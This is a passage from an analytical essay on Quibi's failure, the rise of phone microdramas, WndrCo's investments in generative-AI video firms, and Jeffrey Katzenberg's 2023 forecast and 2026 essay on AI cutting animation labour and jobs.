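In late May, Whitman and Katzenberg began letting Quibi users send shows from their phones to a television, and in July they let them take screenshots. In August, Quibi tried a free version with advertising in Australia and New Zealand. It released an app for Apple TV on 20 October and announced its closure the next day, after failing to find a buyer. More than 200 people lost their jobs.

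Anis Uzzaman, whose firm Pegasus Tech Ventures had invested about $35 million in a late round, thought Quibi had given up too soon. *Why did anyone invest in Quibi?* (Shen, 2020) reports that he asked why a company with $350 million left hadn't dropped its weak titles and tried again. Whitman answered that they had tried different packages, marketing and versions of the app over the summer, and none had worked.

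In January 2021 the streaming company Roku bought the rights to more than 75 Quibi shows for less than $100 million and offered them free, still in short episodes.

Published figures for Quibi's loss conflict. Its two funding rounds add up to $1.75 billion, but Katzenberg later said it had raised $1.65 billion and returned $600 million to investors. Other accounts put the loss at $1.35 billion. That loss and a $600 million return can't both be right, because they add up to $1.95 billion, more than either figure for what Quibi raised.

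Reports from the time of the closure support the larger loss figure. Quibi had spent about $1 billion and had at least $750 million in cash, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in ABI's *A Closer Look Quibi's Demise*. It then had to pay back $358 million and keep $60 million in reserve, which left about $350 million for investors. If the Roku sale added $50 million, investors recovered about $400 million and lost about $1.35 billion.

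Even if investors also received the whole reserve and a full $100 million from Roku, they would have got back about $510 million. Katzenberg's figure of $600 million is possible only if Quibi's bills were lower than expected, or if some of the $358 million also went to investors. He may have left out WndrCo's own stake, which equals the difference between $1.65 billion and $1.75 billion, but that is a guess.

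The earliest investors, including Disney, NBCUniversal, Sony, Whitman and WndrCo, had first claim on the remaining cash. Uzzaman expected none of it but hoped to recover 20% to 40% of his investment from the sale of assets.

### The pandemic and other explanations

In May 2020 Katzenberg attributed "everything that has gone wrong to coronavirus". In October he told CNBC that this answer had been flippant and that it wasn't fair to blame the pandemic alone. In their closing letter, quoted in MIDiA Research's *No surprise*, he and Whitman blamed a weak idea or bad timing, and probably both. In a September 2026 essay on AI, he admitted that he doesn't have all the answers and joked, "take Quibi, for one!" (Pearl, 2026, *Founder of Quibi Posts 2,394-Word Essay on X*).

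The pandemic must have hurt Quibi, which had designed its episodes for people with a few minutes to spare away from home. In April 2020 most of those people were at home with a television. But a week before the launch, Katzenberg had told Screen Daily that the lockdown hadn't changed his forecasts. Sports Business Daily (2020) reported that some Quibi executives pointed to the rise of TikTok in the same months, so people were still watching short videos on their phones. The shortfall is also too large for the pandemic alone to explain. Even if Quibi lost two-thirds of its potential subscribers to the pandemic, it would otherwise have had only about 1.5 million, still far below its target.

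Free rivals are a better explanation than the price, which critics also blamed, because they competed for viewers' time as well as their money. Even during a free trial of Quibi, someone with ten spare minutes already had TikTok and YouTube on the phone. The app dropped out of the 50 most-downloaded free iPhone apps in the United States within about a week, when every new user still got 90 days free. The price may have put off some people who joined in May or June, since they had to start paying after two weeks. But even among the April users, Sensor Tower's 8% wasn't far below the 11% it estimated for Disney+, which was growing fast.

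The pandemic was worse for Quibi than for other streaming services because viewers couldn't watch Quibi on a television at launch. Adding that option in late May didn't visibly revive downloads, but this is a weak test of how much it mattered because the launch publicity had passed by then.

The ban on sharing fits the pattern of downloads better. Quibi advertised heavily and got a burst of downloads, but users could not post clips or even screenshots that might have brought in their friends. Enders Analysis identified this problem in May 2020, along with the lack of a hit show. A hit might have spread by word of mouth despite the ban, but the reviews were poor. Quibi still got ten Emmy nominations in the short-form categories and won two awards, both for the drama *#FreeRayshawn*.

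The weak shows and missing social features probably hurt Quibi most, since both could put people off even during a free trial. An analyst quoted by dot.LA doubted that the lesson would have been different if Quibi had launched a year earlier. She argued that Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat had first built audiences with user-made videos, while Quibi tried to build one from nothing with expensive shows.

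Katzenberg and Whitman had disagreed from early on, but both made the main mistake of misjudging what young viewers wanted. Hollywood executives told TheWrap that Katzenberg had discussed the idea with everyone and ignored those who doubted it. His heavy spending on advertising then made it hard for the company to recover.

### Phone dramas after Quibi

Serial drama for phones became a large business within a few years of Quibi's closure. Microdramas are shot for an upright screen and usually run two or three minutes an episode. The research firm Omdia estimates that they earned $11 billion worldwide in 2025 and will earn $14 billion in 2026. Most of this comes from China, but the projected US share for 2026 is $1.5 billion, six times what Quibi hoped to collect from subscribers in its first year.

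Viewers provide more than 60% of the revenue through subscriptions and other payments, according to Omdia, often after some free viewing. This is evidence against the critics who thought young people would never pay for phone video while YouTube was free. But a viewer who pays for the next episode already wants to know what happens, whereas Quibi charged a monthly subscription for a whole catalogue. ReelShort, one of the leading apps, also promotes its romances on TikTok and YouTube, as Tubefilter (2025) notes, while Quibi's users couldn't post clips.

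The American audience for microdramas is still fairly small. ReelShort has 1.1 million monthly users in the US, while Netflix has about 12 million on phones. ReelShort's US users spend more time on the app, at 35.7 minutes a day compared with 24.8 for Netflix on phones, according to IBC. Quibi claimed 1.3 million active users in May 2020. Quibi's and ReelShort's counts may be based on different definitions of an active user, and Quibi's users were on free trials, but it seems to have attracted about as many people as a successful microdrama app does now.

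Quibi's budget was therefore a bigger problem than the size of its audience. It committed more than $1 billion to one year of programmes, about two-thirds of what all microdrama apps are expected to earn in the United States in 2026. Katzenberg was right that people would follow a serial story on a phone in short episodes, and that many would pay for it. But the microdrama boom does not support the part of the plan that was most his own, making those episodes at Hollywood prices.

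Hollywood has since returned to the format, and Fox is preparing vertical shows. Production may also soon change again. Joey Jia, ReelShort's chief executive, told an industry meeting in June 2026 that AI-made series were getting a much better market response than live action. Patton (2026) reports in *Microdramas Are Exploding* that Jia said he would stop making live action at once if he were purely a businessman.

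## WndrCo and the return to animation with generative AI

### From building companies to backing them

WndrCo, Katzenberg's investment firm, originally planned to start companies or take control of them and then help run them, and Quibi followed that plan. His partner there is Sujay Jaswa, a former Dropbox executive who lectures at Stanford's business school. Jaswa brought experience of software start-ups, which Katzenberg lacked. WndrCo's *About us* gives 2016 as the founding year. The 2017 date given elsewhere may refer to the firm's first fund. WndrCo raised $600 million that year, according to dot.LA's *Jeffrey Katzenberg’s WndrCo Raising New $450 Million Venture Fund*.

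WndrCo calls this approach "Build". Its partners work inside the company, sometimes as temporary chief executive or head of finance. dot.LA's *Hollywood Veteran’s Investment Firm, WndrCo raises $460M* cites Aura and Pango as examples, which both sell online security to consumers. WndrCo has a lot of influence over a company it builds, but it can also lose a lot of money. The $100 million it put into Quibi equaled a sixth of its first fund.

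A venture capital firm pools investors' money to buy stakes in young companies. The stakes are usually too small to give it control. It invests in many companies because it expects most to return little and a few to earn enough to make up for the rest. The managers typically charge about 2% of the fund each year and keep about 20% of any profit, though WndrCo's terms may differ.

WndrCo moved towards this model after Quibi closed. In April 2022 Jaswa signed a regulatory filing for a $450 million fund that had not yet raised any money. In June 2024 the firm announced more than $460 million for new venture capital funds (Los Angeles Times, *Jeffrey Katzenberg’s WndrCo investment firm raises more than $460 million*, 2024). Katzenberg and Jaswa said then that AI would drive the next decade of new companies.

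Part of the money was for seed investments, the earliest and smallest kind. Best of AI's summary of a TechCrunch report lists 15 seed deals a year, averaging $500,000 each. That is only $7.5 million a year, so WndrCo probably meant most of the money for larger stakes. The firm had made venture investments before, joining a $42 million funding round for the cybersecurity company Twingate in 2022, although the summary calls this fund its first for venture capital. Estimates of WndrCo's total assets under management in 2024 range from $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion.

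### What Katzenberg does for the companies

Katzenberg mainly helps the companies sell. Young software companies need meetings with executives who can sign large contracts, and he has spent fifty years getting people to talk to him. The Milken Institute's *Jeffrey Katzenberg* lists six companies that he advises on winning business customers, including Aura, Twingate and Writer, which makes generative AI software for businesses. He also sits on several boards, and WndrCo credits him with leading its investments in the payroll company Deel and the database company Airtable.

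Writer is among WndrCo's more valuable holdings. By December 2024 it had raised more than $300 million, and its investors valued it at $1.9 billion, according to Fortune's *DreamWorks cofounder Jeffrey Katzenberg says top Hollywood writers and showrunners are welcoming* (2024). Anyone who bought in at a lower price has a gain on paper. WndrCo gets cash only when it sells its stake, and outsiders cannot calculate its profit without knowing what it paid.

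WndrCo's investments in AI for film and video are newer and smaller. Cartwheel makes AI tools for animating three-dimensional characters, work that animators still did themselves after the switch from drawings to computers. Cartoon Brew reported that the company raised $10 million in 2025 and hired two veteran Pixar animators.

WndrCo was one of the investors in Reactor's $59 million funding round, which Variety's *Real-Time AI Video Startup Reactor, Founded by Ex-Apple Engineers, Raises $59 Million* (2026) reported in May. Reactor, founded by former Apple engineers, is trying to generate video in real time, while most generators make the user type an instruction and wait for a finished clip.

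The same month, WndrCo joined a $12 million round for TrueShort, a phone app for AI-made films in episodes of one to three minutes, starting with true crime (Business Insider's *Khosla Ventures, Jeffrey Katzenberg, and others are investing $12 million* (2026)). The format is close to Quibi's, at a tiny fraction of the cost. At Quibi's top rate, $12 million would have paid for one two-hour series.

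### The 90% forecast

On 9 November 2023, at a Bloomberg conference in Singapore, Katzenberg made his best-known prediction about AI. He said that in the old days "it took 500 artists five years to make a world-class animated movie". Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* quotes him as predicting, "I don't think it will take 10% of that three years from now."

Five hundred artists working for five years make 2,500 artist-years, so by November 2026 a film should need less than a tenth of that, or fewer than 250 artist-years. The upper limit is equivalent to 50 artists working for five years, or 250 artists working for one.

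News reports disagreed about what would fall by 90%. Cartoon Brew wrote of time or labour. TheWrap referred to cost in its headline, *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI*. Landymore wrote in *The Guy Behind “Shrek” Says AI Is Going to Wipe Out Human* that both the cost and animators' jobs would fall by that much. Katzenberg spoke of artists and years, so he most likely meant the labour in one film, which is the number of artists multiplied by the years they work. If he had meant that both numbers would fall by 90%, a film would take 50 artists six months, or 25 artist-years, which is a 99% cut in labour.

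The cost of a film would fall by a smaller percentage than the artists' labour, because a studio also pays for voice actors, music and computers, and would have to pay for the AI. For example, if artists' wages were 60% of a budget, cutting them by 90% would reduce the budget by 54%, before any spending on AI.

Katzenberg's baseline also looks too high. DreamWorks Animation had 2,200 employees at the start of 2013 and had released ten films in the previous five years. That is about 1,100 employee-years per film, including non-artists such as accountants but excluding outside contractors. Much of the difference probably arises because a small story team works on a film for years before the full crew joins. A film made with 200 artist-years would fulfil the forecast as he worded it, but would use only about 80% less labour than a film at DreamWorks Animation.

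### How the forecast stands

The forecast's three-year period, counted from the speech, ended on 9 November 2026. Testing the forecast properly requires a finished film of comparable quality, with a known crew size and schedule.

In August 2026, the AI studio Arcana Labs announced *The Furry Wild West*, a family feature that will not soon settle whether AI can meet Katzenberg's target of cutting labour by 90%. *AI Studio Arcana Labs to Produce Family Animated Feature* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Arcana will use AI only at the animation stage. If people do the rest in the usual way, the film can meet the target only if animation would normally take more than 90% of the labour. The work required for writing, storyboards and design alone makes that unlikely.

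The deadline is ambiguous too. Katzenberg may have meant that a studio starting a film in November 2026 would need a tenth of the labour, in which case even a one-year production would not finish until late 2027. If he meant that studios would already be releasing such films by then, they would have had to start them at least a year earlier with weaker tools, and his forecast looks premature. In September 2026, less than two months before the deadline, he still placed the savings in the future, when "the barriers and the costs come down".

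The tools have improved. Taipei Times (2026) describes a highly realistic video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, made with the Chinese model Seedance 2.0. But a feature also has to keep its characters and settings consistent for ninety minutes, and its director has to be able to change one gesture without changing the rest of the shot.

Revision takes up much of an animator's time. Katzenberg wrote in 2026 of watching artists redo the same second of film ten times. If AI makes each version almost free, the director may ask for a hundred, and someone will have to judge them all. Peter Schneider warned Katzenberg at Disney in 1989 that good animation came from throwing work away. Cheaper versions would make discarding work less painful, but studios might use part of the savings to make better films instead of reducing crews.

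Job losses are an even worse test of the forecast. The Taipei Times commentary mentions the forecast alongside the loss of 41,000 film and television jobs in Los Angeles over three years, about a quarter of the total. Those figures cover live action as well as animation, and Los Angeles also lost work to the 2023 strikes and to places that offer tax incentives. In Singapore, Katzenberg predicted how much labour one film would need. He did not say that most animators would lose their jobs, although some accounts claim he did. Employment also depends on how many films studios make.

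### The essay of September 2026

Katzenberg took up that question on 23 September 2026 in a long essay on X that reused the title of his 1991 memo. He began with an AI-generated scene that a company founder had shown him in his Silicon Valley office. It reminded him of first seeing *Luxo Jr.*, Pixar's 1986 short film about two desk lamps. *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation* (Lang, 2026) recounts that an old acquaintance who works as an artist later asked him if videos like this would end her profession, and he answered, "Certainly not."

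In December 2024, Katzenberg said that top writers and showrunners were welcoming AI. He later wrote of "growing fear and resistance" among creative people, which he said he understood, but warned that "to resist technology is to risk irrelevance" (Knapp, 2026, *Jeffrey Katzenberg Warns Resisting AI Advancement Is Risking Irrelevance*).

Katzenberg advised artists to stop trying to make AI disappear and to negotiate consent, credit and pay instead. "And the terms are everything," he wrote, as quoted in Geo News' *Jeffrey Katzenberg says Hollywood must accept AI* (2026). He also reminded technology companies that they need creators, as Allard notes in *L'IA va-t-elle détruire Hollywood ?* (2026).

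The producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, had been organising private meetings about AI since 2023. Their group wanted to know how filmmakers could use AI without replacing the people who make films. In August 2026, a month before Katzenberg's essay, it published its first major proposal, which The Ankler summarises as a call to stop treating all AI as the same thing. Katzenberg was therefore wrong if he thought everyone in Hollywood was simply trying to make AI go away.

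Consent and pay are also harder to negotiate than his advice suggests. A studio usually owns the drawings and models its employees make, so an AI company that wants to train on *Shrek* would ask the studio for permission, not the animators. The animators would get a share of the payment only if their contract or union had secured one. Artists have little to bargain with except refusing to work with AI, and they give up some of that leverage if they accept from the start that AI is inevitable.

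### Sound film and the number of jobs

Katzenberg's main historical example is the arrival of sound in the late 1920s. Theatres no longer needed musicians to accompany silent films, and he concedes that the "pit jobs did not come back". But sound also made the film musical, the modern score and sound design possible, and in his view it produced "an art form vastly larger than the one it disrupted". He makes similar claims about colour and computer animation. Geo News reports that he also cited the tools Charlie Chaplin adopted, a slightly odd example because Chaplin avoided full spoken dialogue until 1940.

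The comparison with sound has another weakness besides the fate of the musicians. Sound gave audiences something new, so it could bring more of them to theaters. Katzenberg does expect AI to lead to new forms of storytelling, but most of his argument is about cost, and viewers benefit from lower costs only if studios use the savings to make more films or better ones.

Computer animation is a closer comparison. Katzenberg also drew it at an Axios conference in June 2025, according to *Hollywood Veteran Katzenberg on AI* (Kirsner, 2025). He had switched to computer animation himself at DreamWorks, which eventually led to a larger business, but he acknowledges in the essay that artists lost their places when the studio gave up hand-drawn features.

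Lang objects that Katzenberg says little about how the gains from cheaper films would reach displaced workers. The objection is fair, and Katzenberg's own forecast makes it more pressing. If a film takes a tenth of the labour, studios must make ten times as many films to employ the same number of artists. DreamWorks Animation would have had to release twenty films a year instead of two, or four if AI only halved the labour.

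Selling twenty films would also be a problem. Marketing and distributing *Rise of the Guardians* probably took more than $110 million of its ticket revenue, and AI would not reduce most of that. Twenty releases a year on the same scale would cost more than $2 billion to market and distribute. Films for streaming services or phones need much less publicity, so a large increase in output is more plausible there. Some artists would find work on those films, but not necessarily the people who lose their jobs at the big studios, or at the same pay.

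Katzenberg wrote that a decade in Silicon Valley and his ties to Hollywood gave him "a responsibility to speak honestly to both". He also stands to profit if Hollywood takes his advice, because wider use of AI in film would raise the value of WndrCo's stakes in Cartwheel, Reactor and TrueShort. He probably believes what he wrote, since he has invested accordingly, but artists have good reason to treat his reassurance partly as a sales pitch.

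### A new studio and a start-up

Two days after the essay appeared, Katzenberg said he planned to launch an animation studio that would use generative AI to make films and television programmes. He had been following generative AI closely for about eight months. He told Waxman (2026), in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*, that it was time for artists to "seize the day", and that if barriers and costs fell, "there will be more jobs". His claim about jobs went further than the essay's passages on cheaper films, where he had promised "more seats at the table".

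The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported, also in September, that Katzenberg was starting a company with Bill Peebles, who had run OpenAI's video app Sora. People familiar with the plan said the company would train its own video models and try to win over filmmakers. The founders were still talking to potential investors.

It is unclear whether the studio and the start-up are the same company. Making films and training video models are different businesses, though one company could do both. The Information's 23 October newsletter, *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off*, described Katzenberg and Peebles as teaming up to launch "a new AI film company", which sounds more like the studio.

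Whether Katzenberg rents video models or trains his own affects how much money he needs and what he risks. A studio that rents other companies' models can start small and spend most of its budget on artists and stories, but it takes the loss if a film flops, as DreamWorks Animation did. Training a competitive video model requires a lot of expensive computing before anyone has made a film with it, and rivals may soon release something better. The company would then need filmmakers as customers, and some might not want to buy from a competitor. That wouldn't necessarily prevent it from succeeding, since Pixar sold its RenderMan software to other studios for decades while making its own films.

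The start-up would also enter a crowded market. The same October newsletter reported that Utopai, another video AI company, had reached a valuation of $1 billion or more.
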